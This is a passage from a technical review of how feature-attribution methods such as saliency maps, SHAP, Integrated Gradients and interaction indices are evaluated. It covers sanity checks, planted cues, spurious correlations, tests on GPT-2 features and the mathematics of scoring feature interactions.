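A map may also stay the same because it is right for both networks. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that a standard picture of a handwritten digit contains only the digit. An untrained network may respond to the digit too, so an accurate map of either network would highlight it. They therefore designed tasks in which the correct maps differ. In one, they combined a photograph from one group of objects with a photograph from another, such as an espresso with a baboon, and trained a network to name only the object from the first group. Guided backpropagation highlighted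 just the espresso for this network, but both objects for networks that had not learned the task. The plain gradient did equally well.

The evidence is mostly example maps, but it shows that guided backpropagation depends at least partly on the model. The method still isn't safe to use on ordinary photographs, where its map can look the same whether or not the network has learned anything. Yona and Greenfeld conclude instead that a carefully run test may be too weak to separate the methods, since both methods they tested pass.

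Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to using the test for ranking. SSIM contains the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_AB is the covariance between the two maps in a patch, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a constant. If both maps are unrelated noise, the covariance is zero and the factor is close to zero, which counts as an excellent result. A method can therefore climb the ranking by being noisier, and gradients in deep networks are noisy.

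Their other objection is that randomising the top of a network leaves much of it intact. If the lower layers don't respond to a smooth stretch of lake, no layer above them can respond to it either, so an accurate map leaves the lake blank before and after randomisation. Strong signals also tend to stay strong. Binder and colleagues prove that if one group of channels has activations ten times those of another group of the same size, random weights give the weaker group the larger positive contribution in only about 3% of cases. Some networks also have skip connections, which carry signals around a layer. When the team randomised one layer of such a network, its scores for 1,000 classes stayed strongly correlated with the old ones, so an accurate map should hardly have changed.

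Binder and colleagues started from a contradiction between tests. On 1,000 photographs, guided backpropagation clearly beat the gradient and Integrated Gradients in a removal test that replaced regions with blurred copies. This result doesn't fully establish that guided backpropagation reflects how a particular model works, because the outlines of a large central object are likely to matter to most classifiers, and an edge detector might score well for the same reason.

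Later work has kept the test while trying to repair the comparison. *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024) proposes one version that reduces noise by sampling and another that avoids the biased similarity measures. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) compared eight methods on images and found that every method that leaves the gradients unmodified responds to randomisation. Binder and colleagues would treat the result only as a pass or fail, which seems right. If a method fails on a task where the correct map ought to change, that is a good reason not to use it there. But passing is very little evidence that a method works, since a map of pure noise also passes.

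### Planting the answer

To test whether an attribution map highlights the right part of an image, an experimenter has to control what the model uses. Suppose she labels photographs by coin toss, then puts a small blue square on every photograph labelled 1. Nothing else predicts the label, so a network that classifies new photographs correctly must be using the square.

Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, modified datasets so that the right answer was known. They tested saliency maps, attention weights, and rationales, which are parts of the input that a model selects as the basis for its answer. They found deficiencies in these methods, including that attributions did not reliably reveal cues that are hard to see, and recommended testing new methods against known answers before deployment. Earlier, Yang (2019), in *Benchmarking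 Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, compared pairs of models for which a feature's relative importance was known. Some methods were more likely than others to attribute importance to unimportant features.

Planting a cue doesn't guarantee that the model uses it. Bastings and colleagues' protocol for text classifiers, as described by Sarpong and Commey, inserts shortcut words, verifies that the trained model relies on them, and only then checks whether the attribution ranks them near the top. This verification matters for newer models too. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) planted logical rules, such as "either of these triggers" or "both of these triggers", for language models that make decisions. Four models with 4 to 27 billion weights followed the rules in 88.4% to 96.5% of evaluations. In the remaining cases the planted rule was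 not the true explanation, so the benchmark scores attributions only where the model followed the rule.

In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted triggers in an image classifier. They pasted a small picture into one in every 3,000 training images and changed the label, so that a smiley face, for example, made the network classify the image as a bullfrog. The four triggers of this type worked on 92% to 98% of test images. The team ran 16 attribution methods on images containing a trigger and measured the correlation between each method's map and the area the trigger covered. Most methods did little or no better than an edge detector.

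An earlier analysis in the same project had scored the maps by their average pixel difference from a mask with 1 on the trigger and 0 elsewhere. On that measure most methods usually beat the edge detector, but all except one nearly always lost to a blank map. This sounds damning, but average pixel difference isn't a fair measure. The trigger was 64 pixels square in an image 224 pixels square, so it covered about 8% of the image, and a blank map is right about the other 92%. The scores of three imaginary maps show the problem:

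| Map | Average pixel difference (low is good) | Correlation with the trigger (high is good) |
|---|---|---|
| Blank | 0.0816 | Undefined |
| 1 on the trigger, 0.1 everywhere else | 0.0918 | 1 |
| 1 on a single trigger pixel, 0 everywhere else | 0.0816 | 0.015 |

The map in the middle row makes the trigger obvious, yet it scores worse than the blank map. The map in the last row is almost useless, yet it scores slightly better than the blank map. Dark maps score better on this measure, which may also be why the edge detector did badly, since a photograph has edges all over it.

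Correlation is the better choice because a faint, even background doesn't affect it, but it still assumes that every part of the trigger matters equally. If the network recognised the smiley by its mouth, an accurate map would show only the mouth and would score lower for it. That could explain an imperfect score, but it explains less well why the methods did no better than a routine that doesn't use the network at all. The test was also easier for the methods because images containing the trigger had already been found.

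### Cues that nobody suspects

An engineer checking a new model usually doesn't know which misleading cues to look for. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations reveal such a cue anyway. They trained models on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs, adding a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the images of one class. They counted a model as relying on the cue if adding it to other images switched more than 85% of predictions to that class, and as normal if the figure was below 10% for every cue and class.

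When the researchers knew the cue, attributions could detect the tag and the stripes but were less effective for the blur. The researchers also considered an engineer who had only images without the cue, and compared maps from the affected model with maps from a normal one. None of the methods could conclusively distinguish the two models.

An attribution map can be faithful and still fail in this second way, because if an X-ray has no tag, there is no tag to highlight. The defect shows up only on images that contain the cue, so Adebayo and colleagues advise engineers to compute attributions on such images, for the class that the cue favours. An engineer who can follow this advice already suspects a particular cue, and could also test that suspicion by adding the cue to a few images and checking whether the predictions change.

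Attributions also produced false alarms by highlighting the tag in models that did not rely on it. Some of these alarms may be partly correct, because the tag might slightly shift the scores of a model classed as normal even though it rarely changes the model's answer to the favoured class.

The team then gave explanations to 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, and asked whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for deployment. The study included one attribution method, SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image. No explanation helped people spot the bad models if they hadn't been warned about possible cues. SmoothGrad didn't help people who had been warned, either. The only method that helped them was one that tests for a concept the user names in advance, and it helped only when the cues were visible.

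*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) claims the opposite in its subtitle, that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown cues. The paper offers a score meant to be comparable across all types of explanation. A score can show that explanations differ, but an engineer would still have to notice the difference and work out what it means.

### How realistic are planted cues?

Planted triggers are unusually strong, compact and separate from everything else in the picture. The attribution test used triggers pasted into images, but Casper and colleagues also made triggers by relabelling photographs that already contained a fork, an apple, a sandwich or a donut. They consider these perhaps the most realistic of their triggers, because networks also learn on their own to associate forks with food. These triggers worked on only 31% to 43% of test images.

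Cues that models learn on their own can be even harder to show on an attribution map. Adebayo and colleagues cite a network for detecting hip fractures that relied on the type of scanner, which may affect the whole image. A method that can't find a bright sticker is therefore unlikely to do better on a cue like this, but finding the sticker is weak evidence that it would detect the scanner's influence.

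Some benchmarks trade realism for more control. *AttributionLab* (2023) uses synthetic data and synthetic models, which may look primitive next to real data and the networks trained on it, as the paper acknowledges. *XAI-Units* (2025) specifies each model by formula and derives the correct attributions relative to a baseline. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) defines a feature's true importance by intervening on it. These benchmarks can detect when a method credits a feature that the model ignores. They have less basis for marking a division of credit as wrong, because the correct division depends on how credit is defined. For example, Integrated Gradients and Shapley values divide the credit for min(x₁, x₂) differently, so a benchmark that treated either as correct would mark the other wrong.

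No attribution method has consistently performed best on these tests. *AGOP-IxG* (2026) introduces a method for tabular data and a controlled benchmark, and reports that no single method dominates across the benchmark's regimes. It recommends that automated modelling software let users choose the attribution method and see how accurate each one has proved, rather than fixing the method by convention, as is often done now.

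### Changing features inside a language model

Planted cues test whether an attribution method finds the right part of the input. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) applied attribution to features inside a model, where they could change each feature and measure the effect.

The study used GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019 with 124 million weights. Each layer of the model represents text as a long list of numbers that are hard to interpret individually. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites this list as a mixture of a few active features from a large set. Researchers hope that each feature will correspond to something recognisable. The autoencoder in this study had 32,768 features.

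Xie and Al-Moubayed trained a small classifier, called a probe, to read these features and predict whether a sentence from a film review was positive or negative. One version of the probe was linear and correct 76% of the time, and the other was a small neural network, correct 74% of the time. SHAP attributed the probe's output to the features. The researchers then took 116 features that were active reasonably often and had some weight in the linear probe. They increased each one inside GPT-2 and measured how far this moved the model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word. The table gives the rank correlations between the attributions and these effects:

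| Probe | Score | Size of the effect | Direction of the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | SHAP | 0.256 | −0.054 (not significant) |
| Linear | The probe's own weights | 0.096 (not significant) | 0.410 |
| Neural network | SHAP | 0.279 | −0.157 (not significant) |
| Neural network | Integrated Gradients | 0.278 | −0.046 (not significant) |

SHAP thus gave a modest indication of how much a feature mattered, but none that was detectable of the direction of its effect. The finding about size is also fragile. When the researchers repeated the experiment with ten random draws of 20 features, none of the 150 tests remained significant after correction for multiple testing, although samples that small can easily miss a modest effect.

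SHAP explained the probe, while the interventions changed GPT-2, so these figures don't measure SHAP's error rate. SHAP values are exact for the linear probe, so the gap can't come from misdescribing it. The probe may rely on a feature that accompanies positive reviews but doesn't influence GPT-2's next word. Artificially raising a feature may also put GPT-2 in a state it never reaches on ordinary text, and the same objection applies to blacked-out pixels.

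The poor result on direction probably owes a lot to averaging. Xie and Al-Moubayed averaged each feature's SHAP values over 2,000 sentences. For the linear probe this gives

average SHAP value = weight × (average activation in the 2,000 sentences − average activation in 100 background sentences)

Both sets of sentences are random samples from the same collection, so the bracketed difference between their averages should be close to zero, and its sign depends largely on which sentences happened to be drawn. With a weight of 2, an average of 0.51 and a background average of 0.50, the score is 0.02. If the background average had been 0.52, the score would have been −0.02. The probe's own weights don't have this problem, and they did predict direction.

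SHAP values for single sentences did somewhat better than averaged values at predicting the direction of the effect. Across 100 sentences, counting only the features active in each one, their average correlation with direction was 0.144 for the linear probe and 0.094 for the neural network. The correlations for the averaged values were −0.311 and −0.438. But averaging seemed to help predict the size of the effect. For the neural network, the correlation with size was 0.371 for the averaged values and 0.077 for the single-sentence values.

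For the neural-network probe, SHAP, Integrated Gradients and a simpler gradient method correlated much more strongly with one another (rank correlations of 0.42 to 0.80) than with the measured effects. Agreement between methods is therefore poor evidence that any of them has found the features that influence the model.

Xie and Al-Moubayed also built a test with a known answer by editing sentences. They made 100 pairs of sentences by adding a short clause such as "it was wonderful" to a neutral sentence, and another 100 by deleting the only emotional word from a sentence. They then checked whether SHAP ranked the features that had changed above randomly chosen ones. It ranked a changed feature higher 79% of the time for additions and 52% of the time for deletions, where guessing would give 50%.

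They suggest that a deletion makes small changes to many features, each too slight to detect. A simpler reason may be that deleting the word can leave a feature that responded to it inactive, and if that feature is inactive in most sentences, SHAP gives it a value near zero. GPT-2's preference between the two words moved in the expected direction in 77% of the deletions, so deleting the word often had an effect that the attribution didn't assign to any feature.

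## What is lost when each feature gets a single number?

Two features interact when their joint effect on a model's output differs from the sum of their separate effects. In coalition values, the interaction between features i and j is

interaction(i, j) = v({i, j}) − v({i}) − v({j}) + v(∅)

For the product ab at (1, 1) with baseline 0, neither feature adds anything alone and the two together add 1, so the interaction is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1. For the sum a + b, the interaction is 2 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 0. Bordt and von Luxburg (2022), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, use the same expression for the pairwise part of a prediction. For a larger group, they also subtract the contributions of all its smaller subsets.

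The size of an interaction depends on the input and the baseline. Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu (2020), in *How does this interaction affect me?*, give the example of max(0, x₁ + x₂), a standard building block of neural networks, which no sum of one-feature functions can reproduce. With baseline (0, 0), the interaction at (1, 1) is 2 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 0, but at (1, −1) it is 0 − 1 − 0 + 0 = −1. The interaction can also depend on other features. In the product abc, a and b interact when c is 1 but not when c is 0. Tsang and colleagues therefore propose a test that computes the interaction twice, once with all the other features present and once with all of them at the baseline.

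### Interaction and correlation

Whether two features interact depends on the model's function, not on whether they are correlated in the data. The model a + b has no interaction even if b is always a copy of a, and the model ab has one even if a and b are independent. *Shapley Sets* (Sivill and Flach, 2023) uses the word "interaction" for both correlation ("in the data") and interaction ("in the model"), which makes them easy to confuse.

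The formula can conflate them if v uses conditional averages. The earlier model outputs a and ignores its copy b. With conditional averages, v({a}), v({b}) and v({a, b}) are all 1, so the formula gives 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. With a fixed baseline, v({b}) is 0, so the interaction is 0, as it should be for a model that uses only one feature. The examples below all use a fixed baseline.

Correlation between features also causes problems. In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) imagine two fairness audits of the same model, where b is a sensitive feature and c is an exact copy of it. Suppose the model is a + b, each feature averages 0 but equals 1 in this case, and absent features are replaced by their averages given the features present. Then b gets a Shapley value of ½ if the audit lists all three features,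 and 1 if it lists only a and b. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) argues that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete. In one of its simulations, the SHAP order of two features with equal effects on the outcome flipped about half the time. The outcome was a plain sum plus noise, so this instability is a different problem from the ones below.

### Models that share an attribution

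Consider the models a + 2bc and a + b + c at (1, 1, 1) with baseline 0. Sivill and Flach use the first of these to argue against Shapley values. The outputs with some features set to 0 are:

| Features kept | a + 2bc | a + b + c |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| a | 1 | 1 |
| b or c | 0 | 1 |
| a and b, or a and c | 1 | 2 |
| b and c | 2 | 2 |
| All three | 3 | 3 |

In a + 2bc, b adds nothing if it joins before c and 2 if it joins after. Each happens in half the orders, so b's Shapley value is 1, and so is c's. Both models get the attribution (1, 1, 1). But setting b to 0 lowers the first model's output from 3 to 1 and the second's only from 3 to 2, so someone who has only the attribution can't tell which drop to expect.

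Integrated Gradients also gives (1, 1, 1) for both models. The plain gradient distinguishes them, since it is (1, 2, 2) for a + 2bc, and it correctly predicts a drop of 2 if b goes to 0. But it predicts a drop of 4 if b and c both go to 0, and the real drop is 2. No set of scores can correctly predict the effects of removing b, removing c and removing both, because b and c would each need a score of 2 and the two scores would have to add up to 2.

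Features can also be redundant, as in max(a, b) at (1, 1). Removing either feature changes nothing because the other one is still there, while removing both lowers the output by 1. An average and a product get the same Shapley values:

| Model at (1, 1) | Interaction | Shapley values | Output without b | Output without a or b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| max(a, b) | −1 | ½, ½ | 1 | 0 |
| (a + b) / 2 | 0 | ½, ½ | ½ | 0 |
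| ab | 1 | ½, ½ | 0 | 0 |

Someone who wants to change the output of 1 needs to know which of these models they have, because changing one feature brings the product to 0 but leaves the maximum at 1.

Negation is the standard example from language. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) discusses a film review with the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". Hiding "never" changed the model's judgement from positive to negative. Methods that score single words gave positive scores to both "never" and "fails", which did not show that the two words work as a pair.

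An invented example shows how "fails" can get a positive score. Suppose the sentence scores 1 with both words hidden, −1 with only "never" visible, −2 with only "fails" visible, and 3 with both visible. Each word alone lowers the score. Averaging over the two orders in which the words can be revealed gives "never" ½(−2 + 5) = 1.5 and "fails" ½(−3 + 4) = 0.5. A reader who sees "fails" marked as positive might think the model misreads the word, even though it correctly scores "never fails" as positive.

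### How much do models rely on interactions?

These examples support three claims: models use interactions between features, additive scores cannot express those interactions, and people use the scores to draw conclusions that depend on the interactions. If all three are true, single-number attributions will mislead people even when the software computes them correctly.

There is fairly good evidence that models use interactions between features. Kang and colleagues hid random sets of words or sentences from two language models and tested how well different explanations predicted the resulting outputs. One model classified film reviews, and the other, a version of Llama 3.2 with 3 billion weights, answered questions about passages of text. On long inputs, explanations that included interactions were up to 20% more accurate than single-feature scores. The team chose tasks that require combining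 pieces of information, so the gain may be smaller on other tasks. Random masks also hide about half the text, so some of the interactions may come from how the models handle passages with so much missing.

A defender of attributions can reply that many models are nearly additive, which is a serious argument for tabular data. Bordt and von Luxburg note that additive models with few interactions can often match the accuracy of more complex ones. They also prove that Shapley values exactly recover a model without interactions, so each feature's Shapley value depends on that feature alone. This holds even for correlated features if the Shapley values are computed with unconditional averages.

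A model can rely on interactions between features even when a good additive model exists for the same task. Bordt and von Luxburg found that a random forest trained to predict people's incomes relied on interactions among very many features at once. A bank that deploys such a forest can't defend its attributions by pointing out that a simpler model would have been about as accurate.

Whether a model is additive also depends on the scale of its output. Suppose a classifier's log-odds are 2a + 2b, which has no interaction. Its probabilities are 0.50 with neither feature, 0.88 with one and 0.98 with both, which gives an interaction of 0.98 − 0.88 − 0.88 + 0.50 = −0.28. One number per feature could therefore describe this model's log-odds without losing an interaction, but not its probabilities.

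On a German credit dataset, Belahcen and Mussard replaced the equal split of joint effects in Shapley values with shares that depend on how each joint effect builds up as the features change. This changed the ranking of the features in 12.3% of cases, so the choice of split usually didn't affect the ranking on this dataset. But both methods give each feature a single number, which could mislead an applicant who wants to know what one change would do.

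### Sharing credit and forecasting changes

The most common defence of Shapley values is that they share out credit for a prediction and were never meant to forecast what happens if a feature changes. Sarpong and Commey define attribution narrowly, as dividing one prediction among its features. They treat the effect of an intervention as a separate causal question and consider confusing the two a major source of misinterpretation. Sivill and Flach likewise accept that (1, 1, 1) makes sense for a + 2bc as a measure of how much each feature contributed.

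The defence is mathematically correct, and it shows that "Shapley values ignore interactions" is too strong a claim. *L-Shapley and C-Shapley* (2018) presents the Shapley value as an improvement on scoring a word such as "not" by itself, because it averages the word's contribution over many contexts. The numbers 1.5 and 0.5 include the interaction between "never" and "fails", but the reader can't recover it from them.

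However, if a Shapley value is only a share of the credit, it is less clear how to use it. *Feature Importance* (2023) questions why importance should be additive when features interact, and asks what a Shapley value of 7.2 means. It is defined as the feature's average contribution over all orders of adding the features, but an applicant, a doctor or an engineer will rarely have a question that this average answers. Kumar and colleagues advise against Shapley values except in narrow settings where they have a clear interpretation.

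A score of zero is especially easy to misread. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) shows that a feature can be relevant to a prediction and still have a Shapley value of 0. This can happen when a feature's effects cancel out. For example, f = a − 2ab outputs −1 at (1, 1), with a baseline of 0 for both features. Adding a raises the output by 1 if a comes first and lowers it by 1 if a comes after b, so its Shapley value, the average of the two, is 0. Yet removing a raises the output from −1 to 0.

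People do mistakenly infer that a feature has no effect because its Shapley value is near zero. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) cites a 2021 study of cancer trials that estimated how eligibility criteria affected the measured benefit of a treatment. The study concluded that criteria with Shapley values close to zero "had no effect on the hazard ratio", a measure of how the treatment changed patients' risk of death. That may be true of those criteria, but the Shapley values don't establish it, because two criteria could offset each other as a and b do here.

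Some uses of attributions don't depend on interactions. The students who saw that a classifier relied on snow to recognise wolves didn't need to know how snow combined with other features. But someone deciding which feature to change, or whether one can safely be dropped, does need to know how features combine. The argument about interactions therefore succeeds against using attributions to guide action, but is much weaker against using them to spot suspicious features.

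### When attributions do no better than guessing

Bilodeau and colleagues prove a result about a different problem, though it may sound like a general version of this argument. It applies to attribution methods that are both complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A complete method's scores add up to the change from the baseline output. When a model is a sum of one-feature functions, a linear method scores each feature as if its own function were the whole model.

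The theorem is about someone who has only the attribution and wants to choose between two descriptions of how the model behaves near the current input. For example, the output might rise or fall when the applicant's income goes up a little. Sensitivity and specificity are the user's success rates when one description or the other is true, each taken for the least favourable model that fits the description. Bilodeau's group prove that

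sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

A person who ignores the attribution and tosses a coin also gets a total of 1, with ½ for each.

Even in a model with one feature, an attribution that satisfies completeness doesn't show how the output responds to a small change in that feature. Suppose the feature's current value is x = 1 and its baseline is 0. Model A is f(x) = x. Model B is 1.5x up to x = 0.8 and 2 − x above that. Both models output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the current value, so completeness requires an attribution of 1 in each case. But raising x slightly from its current value raises the output of model A and lowers the output of model B. The attribution is the difference between the outputs at the baseline and the current value, so it doesn't depend on how the output changes near either point.

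The theorem requires that the feature can take a range of values around the current one, and that the baseline has some weight outside the neighbourhood of interest. The class of possible models must also be rich enough to combine any local behaviour in question with straight-line pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size meet this last condition, but linear models don't, and for them the attribution does reveal the behaviour. The theorem is about the worst-case model, so it doesn't show that attributions do this badly on a typical one.

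Two further results address typical models. For a family of simple curves, axⁿ − x with the coefficient a drawn at random, the team prove that under certain baselines the sign of the attribution disagrees with the local slope between 25% and 50% of the time. They also trained small networks on five tabular and three image datasets, varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range, and checked whether the attribution predicted the direction or size of the effect on the output. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost all cases. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data. On images, where each feature was a single pixel, no method clearly beat guessing.

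The experiment is somewhat unfair to SHAP and Integrated Gradients, because the team took a high score as a sign that increasing the feature would raise the output. For f = 3a with baseline 0, the attribution at a = −1 is −3, even though increasing a raises the output. To get the direction from the sign, one must first divide the score by the difference between the feature's value and its baseline. This may partly explain why Integrated Gradients generally did better when the baseline was each feature's minimum, since that difference is then never negative. But the team took their rule from published applications, so the poor results are a fair warning about how people use these scores.

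Bilodeau's group also prove that the plain gradient answers the question for small enough changes. For larger changes, they suggest running the model on altered inputs, which is reliable but can take a lot of computation. They give the example of checking whether a 5% change in ten pixels, such as those of a watermark, can move the output by more than 1%. If the model's output cannot change too steeply, about 20,000 runs would detect such an effect over 90% of the time, with no false alarms.

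### How the error grows with the number of features

*Sum-of-Parts* (You, Qu and colleagues, 2023) examines models that predict by adding up one score per feature, and how well any such scores can match the effect of removing every possible set of features. According to the paper, the scores fail when features are "correlated", but in its theorems this means that the target function multiplies the features together, which is interaction in the sense used here.

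Take the product ab at (1, 1) again. Removing a, removing b and removing both each lower the output by 1. If the scores are s and t, the total error over the three removals is

|1 − s| + |1 − t| + |1 − s − t|

Suppose that removing either of two features, or both together, lowers a model's output by 1. Scores of 1 and 1 match the effect of each single removal but overstate the effect of the joint removal by 1, because they add up to 2. Scores of ½ and ½ match the joint effect but understate each single effect by ½. The total error is 1 in both cases, and no other pair of scores makes it smaller.

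For a product of d features, You and colleagues computed the smallest possible total for 2 to 20 features and fitted an exponential curve. They offer exponential growth as a conjecture, but here it can be checked, because for even d the minimum works out at d! / [(d/2)!]² − 1. That does grow exponentially. But so does the number of sets one could remove, and the average error per set falls:

| Features in the product | Smallest total error | Sets that could be removed | Average error per set |
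|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 251 | 1,023 | 0.25 |
| 20 | 184,755 | 1,048,575 | 0.18 |

With 20 features, the average error is lowest when each feature gets a score of 0.1, because most sets contain about ten features and ten such scores add up to the true drop of 1. But when only one feature is removed, these scores predict a drop of 0.1, while the output falls by 1. The Shapley values are even further off, at 0.05 each. The errors are therefore largest for changes to a single feature, which are the changes people are most likely to ask about.

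Averages are even more misleading when features are added to the baseline instead of removed from the input. You et al. show that, for a single product, scoring every feature zero is wrong only for the full set. They therefore use a sum of two overlapping products, where the smallest total error again seems to grow exponentially. With 18 features in that design, scoring every feature zero gives a total error of 128 over 262,144 sets, or about 0.0005 per set. The average is this small because almost every set leaves both products at zero, even though the explanation contains no information.

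You's team also prove that scores for groups of features can eliminate both kinds of error, provided the groups match the products in the function. Such scores would distinguish a + 2bc from a + b + c. They would not help with models A and B above, because each has only one feature.

If a model is additive and its features can only be on or off, with "off" as the baseline, single scores predict the effect of every removal exactly. Bilodeau's theorem doesn't apply because these features can't change by small amounts. The cancer-trial study seems closer to this case, since researchers either apply an eligibility criterion or drop it. A near-zero score could still be misleading there if criteria interact, which researchers can check by dropping them together as well as one at a time.

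## Can an attribution be extended to show interactions?

An attribution can score groups of features as well as single ones. For the model a + 2bc at (1, 1, 1) with baseline 0, one could give 1 to a, 2 to the pair b and c, and 0 to b and c individually. These scores add up to the output of 3 and distinguish the model from a + b + c, which has the same Shapley values.

Every model has an exact list of this kind. Each group's score, which game theorists call its dividend, is its coalition value minus the baseline output and the scores of all the smaller groups inside it. But the list for 20 features can have over a million entries. Shortening it requires setting a maximum group size, known as the order, and choosing a rule for handling the joint effects of larger groups. Such a rule is called an interaction index.

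### Four ways to score a pair

The Shapley interaction index averages the interaction between two features over the sets T of other features that may be present:

index(i, j) = Σ [ |T|! (d − |T| − 2)! / (d − 1)! ] × [ v(T ∪ {i, j}) − v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T ∪ {j}) + v(T) ]

For b and c in a + 2bc, T is either empty or contains only a. Each case has weight ½ and an interaction of 2, so the pair scores 2. Each single feature keeps its Shapley value of 1. The scores add up to 5, although the output is 3, because the joint effect of b and c is included in both the pair's score and their Shapley values.

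SHAP interaction values, which Lundberg and colleagues compute for tree models, correct this. They form a table with a row and a column for every feature. The pair's score is split equally between the cell in row b, column c and the cell in row c, column b. Each feature's own cell holds its Shapley value minus the other entries in its row, so a gets 1, while b and c get 1 − 1 = 0. The table adds up to 3.

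Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2020), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, proposed a different rule. At order two, a single feature's score is what it adds to the baseline by itself. To score a pair, the method takes a random order of the features, keeps only those that come before both members of the pair, and measures the pair's interaction with those features present. The pair's score is the average over all orders. The interaction between b and c is 2 whether or not a comes before them, so the scores are again 1, 0, 0 and 2.

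*Faith-Shap* (Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, 2022) uses regression to score groups of features. It chooses the scores so that, for any set of features, the scores of the groups inside it add up as closely as possible to the model's output for that set. Like Kernel SHAP, it gives the most weight to nearly empty and nearly full sets, and it requires the scores to add up exactly to the output for the full set. Single features and pairs are enough to describe a + 2bc exactly, so Faith-Shap gives the same scores as Shapley-Taylor.

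### Why the axioms no longer settle the matter

Tsai and colleagues take the four axioms that single out Shapley values for individual features and extend them to groups of features. If a model is the sum of two others, its scores must be the sums of their scores (linearity). Features that play the same role must get the same scores (symmetry), a feature with no effect must get zero (dummy), and the scores must add up to the change in output (efficiency).

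These axioms do not determine the scores even for the product ab. Symmetry gives a and b the same score s, and efficiency requires 2s + p = 1, where p is the pair's score. Both conditions hold when s = 0 and p = 1, and also when s = ½ and p = 0. The second solution is the ordinary Shapley values with a zero for the pair. The four axioms therefore permit an index that gives every interaction a score of zero.

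Each index needs a further condition to make it unique. The Shapley interaction index gives up efficiency and uses a recursive axiom to derive the scores of larger groups from those of smaller ones. Dhamdhere and colleagues keep efficiency and require that groups below the maximum size receive no score from a pure product of many features. Tsai and colleagues instead require the best fit to the model's outputs, and they consider this condition more natural than the others. Fumagalli, Kolpaczki and colleagues (2023), however, call the choice of a unique index an open research question in *SHAP-IQ*.

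The conditions lead to different scores when a joint effect involves more features than the order allows. For the product abc at (1, 1, 1), the scores at order two are:

| Index | Each single feature | Each pair | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values plus the Shapley interaction index | 1/3 | 1/2 | 2½ |
| SHAP interaction values | −1/6 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Faith-Shap | −1/6 | 1/2 | 1 |

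SHAP interaction values and Faith-Shap stop matching at four features. For the product abcd, SHAP interaction values are −1/4 for each single feature and 1/3 for each pair, while Faith-Shap gives −1/5 and 3/10.

The function abc outputs 0 when only one or two features are present. Faith-Shap's scores predict −1/6 for one feature and 1/6 for two, while Shapley-Taylor's predict 0 and 1/3. Across these six cases, Faith-Shap's total squared error is half of Shapley-Taylor's. But Faith-Shap gives each feature a negative score even though no feature ever lowers the output, which would be hard to explain to a loan applicant. Shapley-Taylor avoids this by giving the whole output to the pairs. Tsai and colleagues object that this inflates the scores of the largest groups at the expense of the rest. Dhamdhere and colleagues accept that scores at the maximum size include the effects of larger groups,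 and note that a higher order reduces the problem but lengthens the explanation. At order three, both methods give 1 to the triple and 0 to everything else.

When no joint effect involves more than two features, Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap give the same result, and both improve on single-feature scores. In the credit-denial example, Shapley values split a joint effect of 4 between credit history and credit use, so a notice that gave two reasons included neither feature. Either index would give the pair the full 4 and rank it first, ahead of missed payments at 3.

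Belahcen and Mussard's Aumann-SHAP can divide joint effects unequally. It splits each feature's move from the baseline to its new value into m small steps, treats the steps as players, and adds up the Shapley values of each feature's steps. For example, if both features in ab² move from 0 to 1 in one step each, a and b each get ½. With two steps each, they get 5/12 and 7/12, and as the steps become smaller, the shares approach the Integrated Gradients values of 1/3 and 2/3. On a heart-disease dataset, Belahcen and Mussard report that the equal split gave cholesterol the wrong sign and their method corrected it. But the sign is wrong only if credit should depend on the path between the two points, which can't be determined from the model's outputs at those points.

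### The number of groups

Choosing an index doesn't make it affordable. A text of 100 words has 4,950 pairs, 161,700 triples and about 75 million groups of five, and the interaction within each group can depend on which other words are present. Four methods from 2020 to 2025 reduce this work in different ways:

| Method | Group sizes | Main assumption | Model runs for 100 features |
|---|---|---|---|
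| Archipelago | Any, by merging pairs | No large interactions that need some features present and others absent | 10,102 |
| SHAP-IQ | All up to the chosen order | None about which groups matter | As many as the user can afford |
| SPEX | Up to about five | Few groups matter | 31,488 at the setting used in the main tests |
| ProxySPEX | Whatever its trees pick up | Large groups build on smaller ones that also matter | About 1,300 to 5,300 in the tests |

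Archipelago tests every pair of features for interaction, but no larger group. It uses the test of Tsang and colleagues, which measures each pair twice, once with all the other features present and once with them all at the baseline. It squares the two results and averages them. Most model runs can be used for several pairs, so 100 features need only about 10,000 runs. Archipelago then keeps the strongest pairs and merges any that share a feature, so "not" with "very" and "very" with "bad" become one group of three. A group's final score is the model's output with only that group present, minus the baseline output.

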